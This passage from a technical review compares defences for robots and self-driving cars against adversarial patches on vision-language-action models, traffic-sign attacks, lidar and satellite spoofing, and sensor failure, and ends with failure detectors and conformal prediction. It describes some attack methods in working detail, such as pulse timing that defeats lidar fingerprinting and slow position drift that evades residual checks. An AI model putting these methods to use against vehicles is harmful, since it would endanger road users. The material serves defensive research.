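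The proofs are limited to small patches, typically 1 to 3 per cent of the image. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent masking defence, uses the same range on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The guarantee no longer holds if the sticker is larger than assumed or if there are two. Researchers also normally issue the certificate for a clean image whose correct answer they know, but a car has neither a clean image nor the correct answer. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by evaluating certificates on images that already contain a patch.

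A proof about classifying signs also does not cover the detector that must first find the sign. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified detectors, which scored about 69 against a single patch, while NutNet scored 87. For now, developers have to choose between a guarantee and better results against the attacks researchers have tried.

### Defences for vision-language-action models

A robot arm may use hundreds of images during one task, and each movement changes the next image. A proof about one image therefore gives little assurance that the arm will finish the task. Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety lists proofs for whole sequences of movements as an open problem.

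Researchers have instead tried to make VLAs more resistant in practice. Three recent defences protect OpenVLA, an open-source model, on LIBERO's 40 simulated table-top tasks. In experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the patch covers about 5 per cent of the image, twice the area in the traffic-sign proof. Without a defence, the strongest patches make OpenVLA fail every time.

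#### Retraining the image encoder

Xu and colleagues retrain only the image encoder, by minimising

α ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α) ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where v is a clean image, E₀ the original encoder and E the new one. The left-hand term keeps the new encoder's output for clean images close to the original's. The right-hand term pulls its output for patched images towards the same target. The researchers gave the two terms equal weight and restarted the patch from random dots every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder didn't adapt to a single patch.

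This reduced the failure rate under their own attack from 100 to about 66 per cent, but the arm still failed 91 per cent of the time on the long tasks. The method also did little against a new patch that Zhang and colleagues designed, and the arm failed 96.6 per cent of the time under that attack.

The new patch targets the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to an action. It shifts weight from the gripper and the object to itself. Zhang and colleagues' defence, structure-aware fine-tuning, also retrains only the encoder, but uses the original model, run on clean images, as a teacher. It trains the encoder to keep three things close to the teacher's: its output for each part of the image, the attention behind the actions, and the relationships between the parts that matter for the instruction.

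Structure-aware fine-tuning reduced failures under the new patch from 100 to 28.6 per cent. The model fails on 23.5 per cent of tasks even without a patch, so little of the attack's effect remained. Without the part of the training that protects attention, failures on one group of tasks rose from 17.0 to 87.5 per cent. The researchers optimised the patch again after training the defence, which makes this an adaptive test. But they used the same method for the new patch, and it targets the same attention that the defence protects. An attack with a different target might do better, and Zhang and colleagues leave attacks by other teams to future work.

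They also tested the defence on a real PiPER arm, which picked and placed objects, opened a drawer and stacked things. They ran 100 trials in each condition.

| Condition on the real arm | Average success |
|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 72.0% |
| Printed patch, no defence | 23.0% |
| Printed patch, Xu and colleagues' encoder training | 40.7% |
| Printed patch, structure-aware fine-tuning | 65.0% |

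This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the simulator. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers tested every model with the same printed patch and didn't print one optimised against the defended model. They also didn't report how the defended arm performed without a patch.

#### Editing images at run time

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenVLA unchanged and edits its camera images while the robot works. It looks for parts of the image that keep attracting the model's attention. The arm and gripper attract attention for good reason, so RECLAIM uses the joint angles to calculate where they should appear and discounts those areas.

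It then tries up to nine edits on each suspicious region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the model on each version. It favours edits that free the model's attention and make its next action more certain. Before accepting an edit, it checks that a different type of edit leads to similar attention over the rest of the scene. If no edit qualifies, it leaves the image unchanged. RECLAIM normally keeps an edit for 20 control steps before repeating the full search, and also reconsiders regions it edited recently.

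Zhu and colleagues ran each of the 40 tasks six times, from two starting positions with three patch placements each. Under UADA, a published attack that pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, the defence raised the success rate from 0 to 52.92 per cent overall, and to 70 per cent on the best of the four groups of tasks. Under three other attacks, the success rate reached between 38 and 55 per cent. NORA, a second VLA, improved only from 37 to 40 per cent under UADA, but the patch had harmed it less to begin with.

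The paper's headline figure of 95 per cent is the share of tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once in six runs. A robot with a 50 per cent chance of success on each run would score 98 per cent, so the figure shows how widely the successes were spread across tasks and does not measure the robot's reliability.

The defended model takes 549 milliseconds per decision on average, about twice as long as the undefended model. That average combines ordinary steps, which take 263 milliseconds, with full searches, which take almost 5.9 seconds each. A delay that long is acceptable in a simulator but not when a person is reaching across the table in front of a robot.

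RECLAIM can also make performance worse when there is no attack. On clean images, overall success hardly changed, but success on long tasks fell from 50 to 30 per cent. That is a difference of only four runs in twenty, so it could be chance. With a harmless grey square in view, success on long tasks fell from 53 to 28 per cent over 60 runs, which is harder to put down to chance.

The table compares the three defences. The comparison in the UADA row is only rough, because the teams used different patches, placements and numbers of runs.

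| | Xu and colleagues' encoder training | Structure-aware fine-tuning | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under UADA, before and after | 3% → 22% | 3% → 73% | 0% → 53% |
| Success without a patch, before and after | 75% → 73% | 77% → 77% | 69% → 68% |
| Extra time per decision | None | None | 284 ms on average |
| Patch optimised again against the defence | Not reported | Yes, in simulation | No |
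| Test on a real arm | By Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No |

On this evidence, structure-aware fine-tuning is the best choice for developers who can retrain the encoder. Those who can't could use RECLAIM if the robot can safely pause. RECLAIM's tests used patches made in advance, so nobody yet knows how well it would work against an attacker who, for instance, placed a patch right beside the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention.

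### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Researchers usually test patches on models they can download, but products may respond differently. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published hiding attacks and optimised each against two public detectors, which gave six attacks on each type of sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25-mile-an-hour speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on a parking-garage roof in sunshine.

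The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. But the other two attacks hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. An attacker needs only one patch that works, so that car is vulnerable despite the low average. The success rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work on these cars. The attack with the highest rate in those papers, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one of the successful attacks had a rate of only 18.9 per cent.

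Three runs are also a small sample. If an attack fails in all three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the way the cars store signs is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A patch therefore has to work only once to make such a car store a false sign, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it.

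If f₁, f₂ and so on are the chances of success at each moment, and the moments are independent, then

- chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ
- chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Suppose there are ten such moments. An attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each one has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it at all ten. An attack that plants a false sign only 10 per cent of the time at each one has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

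Successive images of the same sign are not independent, because a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The true chance of success is therefore higher than these figures for hiding and lower for planting. If a patch worked either in every image or in none, the chance would be 90 per cent for hiding and 10 per cent for planting.

In Wang and colleagues' measurements, one hiding attack succeeded on 57 per cent of images on average, but its overall chance of success was 6.6 per cent when they applied a version of the formula to its results at different distances. Against models that the attacker had no access to, another team's method had an estimated 12 per cent chance of hiding a stop sign and a 64 per cent chance of making the model detect one that wasn't there.

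But storage cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that was fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' vision models must matter too, but the manufacturers don't publish these.

For a developer, the formulas mean that a defence against hiding can be imperfect, because it has to expose the sign only once. A defence against false signs has to work every time. The developer could require several detections before the car stores a sign, but this shifts the risk instead of removing it. In the ten-moment example, the chances would be:

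| Detections needed to store a sign | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

A missed stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, while a false one can make a car brake in front of traffic, so the right setting depends on the hazard assessment. A separate source of information, such as a map of stop signs or a second type of sensor, could reject false signs without making real ones easier to hide. But for 12 of the 13 leading car brands that document camera-based sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system uses anything except the camera.

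## Checking cameras, lidar, radar and positioning against one another

A printed patch that hides a person from a camera does not change how long a laser pulse takes to reach that person and return. A car or robot with both a camera and a lidar can compare the two sensors' readings. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If the same cause affects both sensors, their readings may not disagree.

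### What a second sensor adds

A camera records colour and texture but has to infer distance. Lidar measures distance to within centimetres by timing light, but cannot read most signs. Radar times radio waves instead. It also measures speed directly and works through fog, but is less precise about direction. Satellite positioning gives the machine's location, and inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation without any outside signal.

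Fusion software combines these readings. If two sensors measure distances x₁ and x₂, and their errors have variances (average squared errors) of σ₁² and σ₂², the usual formula gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If a lidar is typically wrong by 10 centimetres and a camera by 1 metre, the lidar gets 99 per cent of the weight in the combined estimate. This weighting is best while both sensors work normally, but an attacker who shifts the lidar reading by 5 metres moves the combined estimate by 4.95 metres. The software should therefore compare the readings before it merges them.

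Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They found that fusion helps against attacks on a single sensor, but attackers who plan for it can still corrupt the combined result. One attack alters only the lidar data, placing false points where the fusion software relies on lidar most. Another uses a physical object shaped so that both the camera and lidar software miss it.

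Some weaknesses that sensors share are harder to notice. Sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope vibrate and register a rotation that isn't happening. Three identical gyroscopes would all fail at the same pitch, so flight controllers such as Pixhawk combine inertial sensors that resonate at different pitches. Some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's movement, so a false satellite signal can distort the lidar data too.

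Sensors can also disagree when each is working as designed. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to make lidar detect objects that do not appear in the camera image. Ordinary reflections also cause such mismatches, which many cross-checks assume are rare and indicate a laser attack.

### Early fusion, late fusion and separate channels

| Design | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
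|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | One network receives raw or lightly processed data from every sensor | Faint evidence from several sensors can add up to a detection | A false signal can affect the whole result, and its origin is hard to trace |
| Late fusion | Each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the lists of objects | Disagreements remain visible | An object too faint for each detector alone is lost |
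| Separate channels | Two complete systems run from sensor to brake, and either can stop the machine | A failure in one system leaves the other working | Higher cost, and a false alarm in either system stops the machine |

A pedestrian at dusk may appear as a dark smudge in the camera image and five points in the lidar scan. An early-fusion network may detect the person by combining the two, while separate camera and lidar detectors might each miss the person. But if an attacker plants five lidar points beside a real shadow, the early-fusion network may detect a person who isn't there.

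A developer can use early fusion for normal operation and add a simpler, separate channel for emergencies. In the hospital delivery robot, a second lidar could cut power to the wheels when anything solid comes too close, regardless of the main software's output. The channels must be separate in practice, because the same laser attack can work on two lidars of the same model, and two computers on one power supply can fail together.

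### The dispute over relying on cameras alone

Tesla's cars drive using cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make driving less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Supporters of Tesla's approach add that cameras are cheap and that people drive by sight. A car without lidar is also immune to lidar spoofing.

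Musk has identified a real problem, as the 99 per cent weighting shows, but removing the lidar takes away one way of noticing the camera's errors and leaves them uncorrected. Overlapping cameras can reveal that one of them is dirty or has failed, but low sun and darkness affect them all, and a patch can cause errors in several at once.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Lidar might not have helped, since it also performs poorly in fog and dust. Differences in crash rates between companies' fleets do not show whether lidar helps either, because the companies' operations differ in much more than their sensors. Still, the case for a second type of sensor is stronger in a driverless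 car than in one with an attentive driver, who can notice what the cameras miss.

### Varying the laser pulses

A lidar calculates distance from an echo's delay t as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A one-nanosecond error in the delay changes the distance by 15 centimetres. To fake a convincing car, an attacker must therefore know almost exactly when the lidar will fire.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine commercial lidars. On the VLP-16, an older model with predictable timing, they planted more than 6,000 false points in shapes of their choice. They could not do this on any other model they tried. Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, originally to avoid interference from other lidars, and this scatters the false points.

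How much randomised timing helps depends on the software that interprets the points. The researchers used their measurements to simulate attacks on versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on different datasets. For the version in Apollo, an open-source driving system, randomised timing cut the success rate of false vehicles from 88 per cent to an average of 10 per cent. A version trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected the false vehicle every time. That version could recognise a real vehicle from as few as ten points, so scattered false points could easily trigger a detection, but it was harder to hide a real vehicle from it.

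Hiding an object requires less precision. In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker floods the lidar with pulses so that false echoes at random distances replace the real ones. Randomised timing does not prevent this. A lidar with pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and ignores echoes without the right gap. In simulations, a vehicle drove at 40 kilometres an hour towards a parked car. With each of three other lidars, the vehicle crashed in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres away. It never crashed with the XT32, a lidar that uses fingerprinting.

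More complex fingerprints reduce the lidar's range, because eye-safety limits cap the total laser power. If the lidar splits the power between N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so four pulses would halve it.

In a follow-up presented in 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues defeated the simple fingerprints. They sent a pulse every 42 nanoseconds at the XT32 lidar, which varies the gap between its pulses from 250 to 450 nanoseconds. At that rate, some pair of attack pulses comes close to any gap the lidar might use. To keep the attack laser from overheating, they paused it while the lidar scanned in other directions. They removed 96 per cent of the points in a 20-degree sector, whereas the original attack had removed at most about 20 per cent.

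They then moved to a private road, where an aiming device beside the lane tracked an approaching car from about 110 metres away. A person drove the car in the high-speed tests, and driving software controlled it in the two low-speed tests.

| Lidar and attack | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon, randomised timing; hide a pedestrian | 60 km/h | Hidden 96–100% of the time at 20–70 m, and 85% at under 20 m |
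| Hesai AT128, fingerprinting; hide a pedestrian | 60 km/h | Hidden 100% of the time at 40–70 m, 87% at 30–40 m and 50% at 20–30 m |
| VLP-32c, older model; hide an inflatable car | 5 km/h | The vehicle hit it; without the attack it stopped 7 m short |
| VLP-32c, older model; plant a false wall | 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and stayed there during the attack |

With the AT128, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time at 20 to 40 metres even without an attack, so the laser may have contributed nothing to the 50 per cent figure at 20 to 30 metres. Beyond 50 metres the detector normally found the pedestrian every time, so the attack clearly worked there. The Horizon result is more alarming, because a pedestrian who stays hidden until 20 metres appears too late for the car to stop. The researchers give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres an hour, and a reaction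 time of half a second adds another 8 metres.

The vehicle in the crash test detected objects by lidar alone. Sato and colleagues call fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense", citing published attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, but their own road tests did not try to deceive a fused system. The tests show only that a car should not depend on lidar alone.

A newer fingerprint varies the strength of the two pulses as well as the gap. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a prototype chip for a lidar that accepts an echo only if

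|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt is the gap it sent, r the ratio of the two pulses' strengths, Δt̂ and r̂ the values it measured, and τ and ε the permitted errors. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their strength, so the ratio survives the journey. An attacker now has to match two random numbers instead of one.

For a pedestrian 40 metres away indoors, the share of correct measurements under attack rose from 0 to 73 per cent. But the researchers applied the strength check to recorded data from only two scans and tested only the original high-frequency attack. An attacker who captures the lidar's own pulses and sends them back would copy both numbers.

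### Checking shadows and movement

Software can also test whether the points make physical sense. A solid object blocks the laser, so the lidar should receive no echoes from the space behind it. If the lidar stands at height H and an object of lesser height h reaches to distance d, the empty "shadow" on the ground extends for

l = d × h / (H − h)

A 0.9-metre-high object 10 metres from a lidar at a height of 1.8 metres therefore casts a 10-metre shadow.

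*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) examined 607 objects in recorded street scenes and identified shadows for 98.3 per cent of them. Its software recognised abnormal shadows with more than 94 per cent accuracy and took at most 21 milliseconds per object on average. However, the paper assumed an attacker who could plant no more than 200 false points. Each false point replaces a real one from farther away, so planting an object also clears some of the space behind it. Within about 10 metres of the car, the ground returns too many points for 200 false ones to clear a convincing shadow, but they can do so farther away.

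Sato and colleagues later injected 6,000 points on the VLP-16, which breaks that assumption even at close range. Randomised timing on newer lidars prevents attackers from creating such precise shapes. This should make shadow checks useful again, but Sato and colleagues left combining the two defences to future research.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes software that searches for shadows, or empty regions, with no known object in front of them. If an attacker hides an object from the detector, its shadow may remain. The method is less promising against high-frequency removal, which can also scatter false points across the shadow.

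Real objects also move continuously. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced a check on the motion of detected objects. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea directly to lidar points. It predicts where each group of points from earlier scans should now be, and flags groups in the new scan that match none of them. In recorded driving data with simulated attacks, it caught more than 85 per cent of false objects and wrongly flagged fewer than 10 per cent of normal scans. At that rate, a lidar that scans ten times a second could still produce almost one false alarm every second.

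A child who runs out from behind a van also won't appear in earlier scans. Software that deleted every flagged object would delete the child, so a flag should lead to caution and further checks. An attacker can also make a false object persist. Zhang and colleagues' review describes how a false vehicle at medium range, moving steadily over several scans, could make the prediction software expect a collision and cause the car to brake hard. Creating this false vehicle is easier than planting an object within 5 metres of the car.

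Jamming produces a distinctive random pattern in the lidar points, so checks on those points can usually detect it, but they cannot restore a pedestrian that the jamming has hidden. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore works on the complete signal that the receiver recorded, before the lidar reduces it to points.

### Satellite positioning and the residual test

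A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, which an attacker can imitate. The vehicle can test each reading against a prediction based on its last position and its inertial sensors. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, r. If their errors are independent, the variance of the residual, S, is the sum of their variances. The normalised residual test compares r²/S with a threshold.

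The score r²/S compares a satellite reading with the predicted position, where r is the difference between them and S is the variance of that difference. If the errors follow a bell curve and both sources work normally, the score exceeds 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time, so 6.63 can serve as an alarm threshold. If the reading differs from the prediction by 3 metres along the road and the variance is 1 square metre, the score is 3²/1 = 9, which triggers an alarm. But at ten independent readings a second, or 600 a minute, the same threshold gives about six false alarms a minute.

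Reducing this to one false alarm a day requires a threshold of about 23.6. The test would then not flag any disagreement below 4.9 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The system could instead keep the 1 per cent threshold but wait for three alarms in a row. If the readings were independent, that would happen by chance about once every 28 hours. But a signal that bounces off a building can produce many wrong readings in succession, so false alarms would be more common. More accurate sensors help most, because a smaller variance makes the same 3-metre error score higher.

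#### Why gradual errors are harder to catch

The software uses each accepted reading to update its estimate of the vehicle's position, and bases its next prediction on that estimate. An attacker can exploit this by moving the false position slowly. Suppose the software shifts its estimate by a tenth of each residual, and the false position drifts by 5 centimetres per reading, or half a metre a second. The estimate follows the drift and settles 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 metres behind it. This adds only about 0.25 to the average score, yet after ten seconds the estimate is wrong by about 4.5 metres, whereas a sudden jump of that size would have scored 20.

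Averaging many residuals makes a steady lag easier to detect, because random errors tend to cancel out. Over 100 independent readings with a variance of 1 square metre, the average would normally stay within about 0.2 metres of zero, so a lag of 0.5 metres would be detectable. But 100 readings take ten seconds, by which time the car may have left its lane. A slower drift produces a smaller lag and takes even longer to detect.

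The software can also keep a second position estimate that never uses satellite readings, but small inertial errors accumulate in it. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t², or 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Inertial sensors are therefore good at exposing sudden changes in the satellite readings, but detecting slow ones takes a reference that doesn't drift, such as a map.

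Zhang and colleagues' review describes real versions of this attack, in which the false signals first match the genuine ones, then gradually overpower them. In one study, the attackers waited for moments when the satellite reading could override the other sensors, then shifted the position estimate far enough to take a vehicle off the road. Another defence compares several receivers. Receivers at opposite ends of a truck should give positions several metres apart, but a single false transmitter tends to give them both the same position.

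#### Comparison with a map

Many self-driving cars also find their position by matching lidar scans to a stored map, and can apply the residual test to the difference between the map position and the satellite position. But the map does not protect against an attack on the lidar. In experiments with real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular lidar-matching methods.

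Older attacks of this kind often fail where there are many distinctive shapes to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed one that also works in cities and indoors, by changing the false points over time. Their defence compares the lidar position with inertial dead reckoning, which adds up the vehicle's own measured movements. It detected the attacks and reduced the position error they caused. It needs no extra hardware on most vehicles, but like any inertial check, it has a problem with slow drift.

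### Rain, fog, dirt and dead sensors

Bad weather is far more common than an attack and can affect several sensors at once. One standard definition of visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of a light beam remains. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from an object at that distance has 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of its strength in clear air. The camera's view also fades in fog, but radar loses much less of its signal. Rain can cause false echoes close to the lidar and leave drops on the camera lens, and a patch of mud may blind part of a sensor while the rest works normally.

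Fusion works better if the software adjusts each sensor's weight as its accuracy changes. In the earlier example, the lidar had 99 per cent of the weight when its typical error was 10 centimetres. If fog raised that error to 2 metres and the camera's stayed at 1 metre, the formula would reduce the lidar's weight to 20 per cent. This works only if the software detects that the lidar has become less accurate. It can check for missing data, count the lidar's echoes, or look for parts of the vehicle's own body that should always be in view.

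A failed sensor is a particular problem for early fusion, because the network may never have trained without that input. Developers can switch off sensors at random during training so that the network learns to work with the rest. Late fusion loses only one list of objects, but it must treat the missing list as "no information" rather than "no objects".

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested 24 object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They added 27 types of disturbance, including rain, snow, fog and strong sunlight, to recorded driving data. Detectors that combined lidar and cameras were generally more robust, while camera-only detectors were very vulnerable to disturbed images. Disturbances related to motion caused large drops in performance in every type of detector. These results support combining the sensors to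 handle ordinary degradation, but adding artificial fog to a recording does not reproduce the effects of a wet sensor or show how the car would drive.

### Choosing what to do when sensors disagree

The simplest response is to vote. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of real objects and reports a false one in 1 per cent of empty scenes:

| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed | False objects accepted | Power of an attacker who controls one sensor |
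|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.01% | 1.99% | Can plant an object |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1.99% | 0.01% | Can hide an object |
| At least two of three report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | Cannot do either alone |

The figures that favour a two-out-of-three vote assume that the sensors' errors are independent. In thick fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a pedestrian and outvote the radar, which has detected the person. If an attacker hides objects from one sensor, the other two must both detect them, and the share of objects missed rises from 0.03 to 1.99 per cent.

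Distrusting a sensor makes sense when there is separate evidence against it, such as the random pattern of a jammed lidar or a lens covered in mud, but disagreement with the other sensors is not enough. If the software always dropped the sensor that disagreed, an attacker who deceived two of three sensors could make it discard the only correct one. The software also needs to stop using any data that depends on the suspect sensor, including lidar scans corrected with a false satellite position.

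When it is unclear which sensor is wrong, slowing down is often the best first response. Sato and colleagues recommend it for cars that detect a lidar attack. Slowing from 60 to 30 kilometres an hour cuts the braking distance from 20 metres to about 5. In their tests of the Livox lidar at 30 kilometres an hour, the detector found the hidden pedestrian about a fifth of the time at 10 to 20 metres and a third of the time at closer range. A slower car therefore has some chance of stopping in time.

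The right response also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If the hospital robot's lidar detects something that its camera does not, the robot can slow to walking pace or stop, which delays the meals. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a wall that isn't there may cause a collision, so it should slow gradually while it gathers more readings, unless the object is too close to wait. The vehicle has to stop once its remaining sensors can no longer cover the path ahead, but this also lets an attacker with a laser halt it wherever they choose.

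## Recognising unfamiliar situations and handing over or stopping

Comparing sensors can expose a false reading, but working sensors can also agree on a scene that the software never learned to handle. If a power cut turns off a traffic light, the camera records this correctly, but it may be unclear what the car should do next. The machine then needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and a safe action to take when that likelihood is too high.

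### Disagreement and distance from the training data

One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several models on the same examples and compare their outputs. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs but constrains them much less on unfamiliar ones, so their answers to those tend to differ more. Running five copies of a large VLA takes five times the computation, so researchers often draw several actions from one model instead and measure their spread. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that drawing ten actions instead of one slowed two VLAs, π₀ and π₀-FAST, by factors of about 1.5 and 2.2.

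Disagreement among sampled actions is an imperfect sign of error. If an arm can reach round a vase on either side, the samples will differ although both routes are fine. Agreement can also mislead. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) put the same planning question to a language model 20 times with different worked examples, and in some scenarios the model never chose the correct plan.

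Comparing plans that the robot has already made takes less computation. A VLA that plans 50 actions, carries out five and plans again has 45 old actions to compare with the new ones. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the two plans relative to the arm's speed, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the result over time, since an occasional change of plan is normal.

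Their second signal is distance from the training data. They record the numbers in the VLA's last layer, f, for every training image, and calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The squared distance of a new input is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number, this reduces to r²/S, the score used for satellite readings. A large distance means the input is unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous. A mug in a new colour may be easy to pick up, and a robot can drop a familiar one.

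Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold. They tested this on six real-robot tasks with about 80 runs each, setting each threshold to allow roughly 5 per cent false alarms. Results for two of the tasks show how much performance varies with the task and the VLA:

| Task and VLA | Failed runs detected | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 52% | 0% |
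| Blocks, π₀.₅ | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, π₀.₅ | 69% | 33% |

The detector adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision and needs no examples of failure. But it can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, because the robot's plans are consistent and the scene is familiar. Seligmann and colleagues warn against using it as the only safeguard around people.

### Detectors trained on a VLA's internal states

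Developers can train a detector on examples of failure if they have them. SAFE is a small network that takes the numbers from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks, then tested it on different tasks. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, and is 50 per cent for guessing.

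On new simulated tasks, SAFE averaged 78 per cent. The best method using distance from past runs reached 74 per cent, the spread of ten sampled actions reached 71, and the VLA's probabilities for its own outputs reached at most 62. On a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs per task, no method exceeded 64 per cent on new tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures in the real tasks were more varied and had less in common internally.

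Such tests can easily overstate how well a detector works. The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only counted seconds would appear perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring every run of a task at the same elapsed time, the length of the shortest run.

Another weakness is that SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even those before the mistake. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a detector to locate the failing actions using only labels for how each run ended. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses labels that mark when a failure begins and when the robot recovers, if it does.

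In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count only alarms that come no later than the failure, because later ones are of limited use. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake and discard the rest. A commercial language model found the moment of failure in each video for about one cent per failed run.

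The reported score is the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Flagging runs at random from the start would score about 20 per cent.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE (one version) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks using familiar skills | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Simulation, new skills | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real Kinova arm, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% |
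| Real Kinova arm, new tasks | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Training on the run-up to a failure therefore helped with new skills in simulation, but on new tasks with the real arm neither detector did much better than chance. The warning may also be short, because an alarm in the same step as the failure counts as timely. Failed grasps, the most common failure on the real arm, happened on average 4.7 seconds into a run. The hospital robot would need 1.3 seconds, including its reaction time, to stop from full speed.

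Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how often the robot fails. If p is the share of runs that fail, β the share of those that the detector flags, and α its false-positive rate, then

chance that an alarm is right = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

About 58 per cent of the runs in VLA-TuG's main simulated dataset failed. If a detector caught 60 per cent of those failures and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the successful runs, about 81 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On a robot that fails in one run out of 20, only 14 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A robot that fails less often therefore needs a detector with a lower false-alarm rate, or its staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

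### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a decision with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects N example requests and labels the correct plan for each.
2. The language model proposes four plans, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and gives each a probability. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability of its correct plan, so a high score means that the model did badly.
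3. The developer chooses an error allowance ε and sorts the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In operation, the robot keeps every plan for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one plan remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

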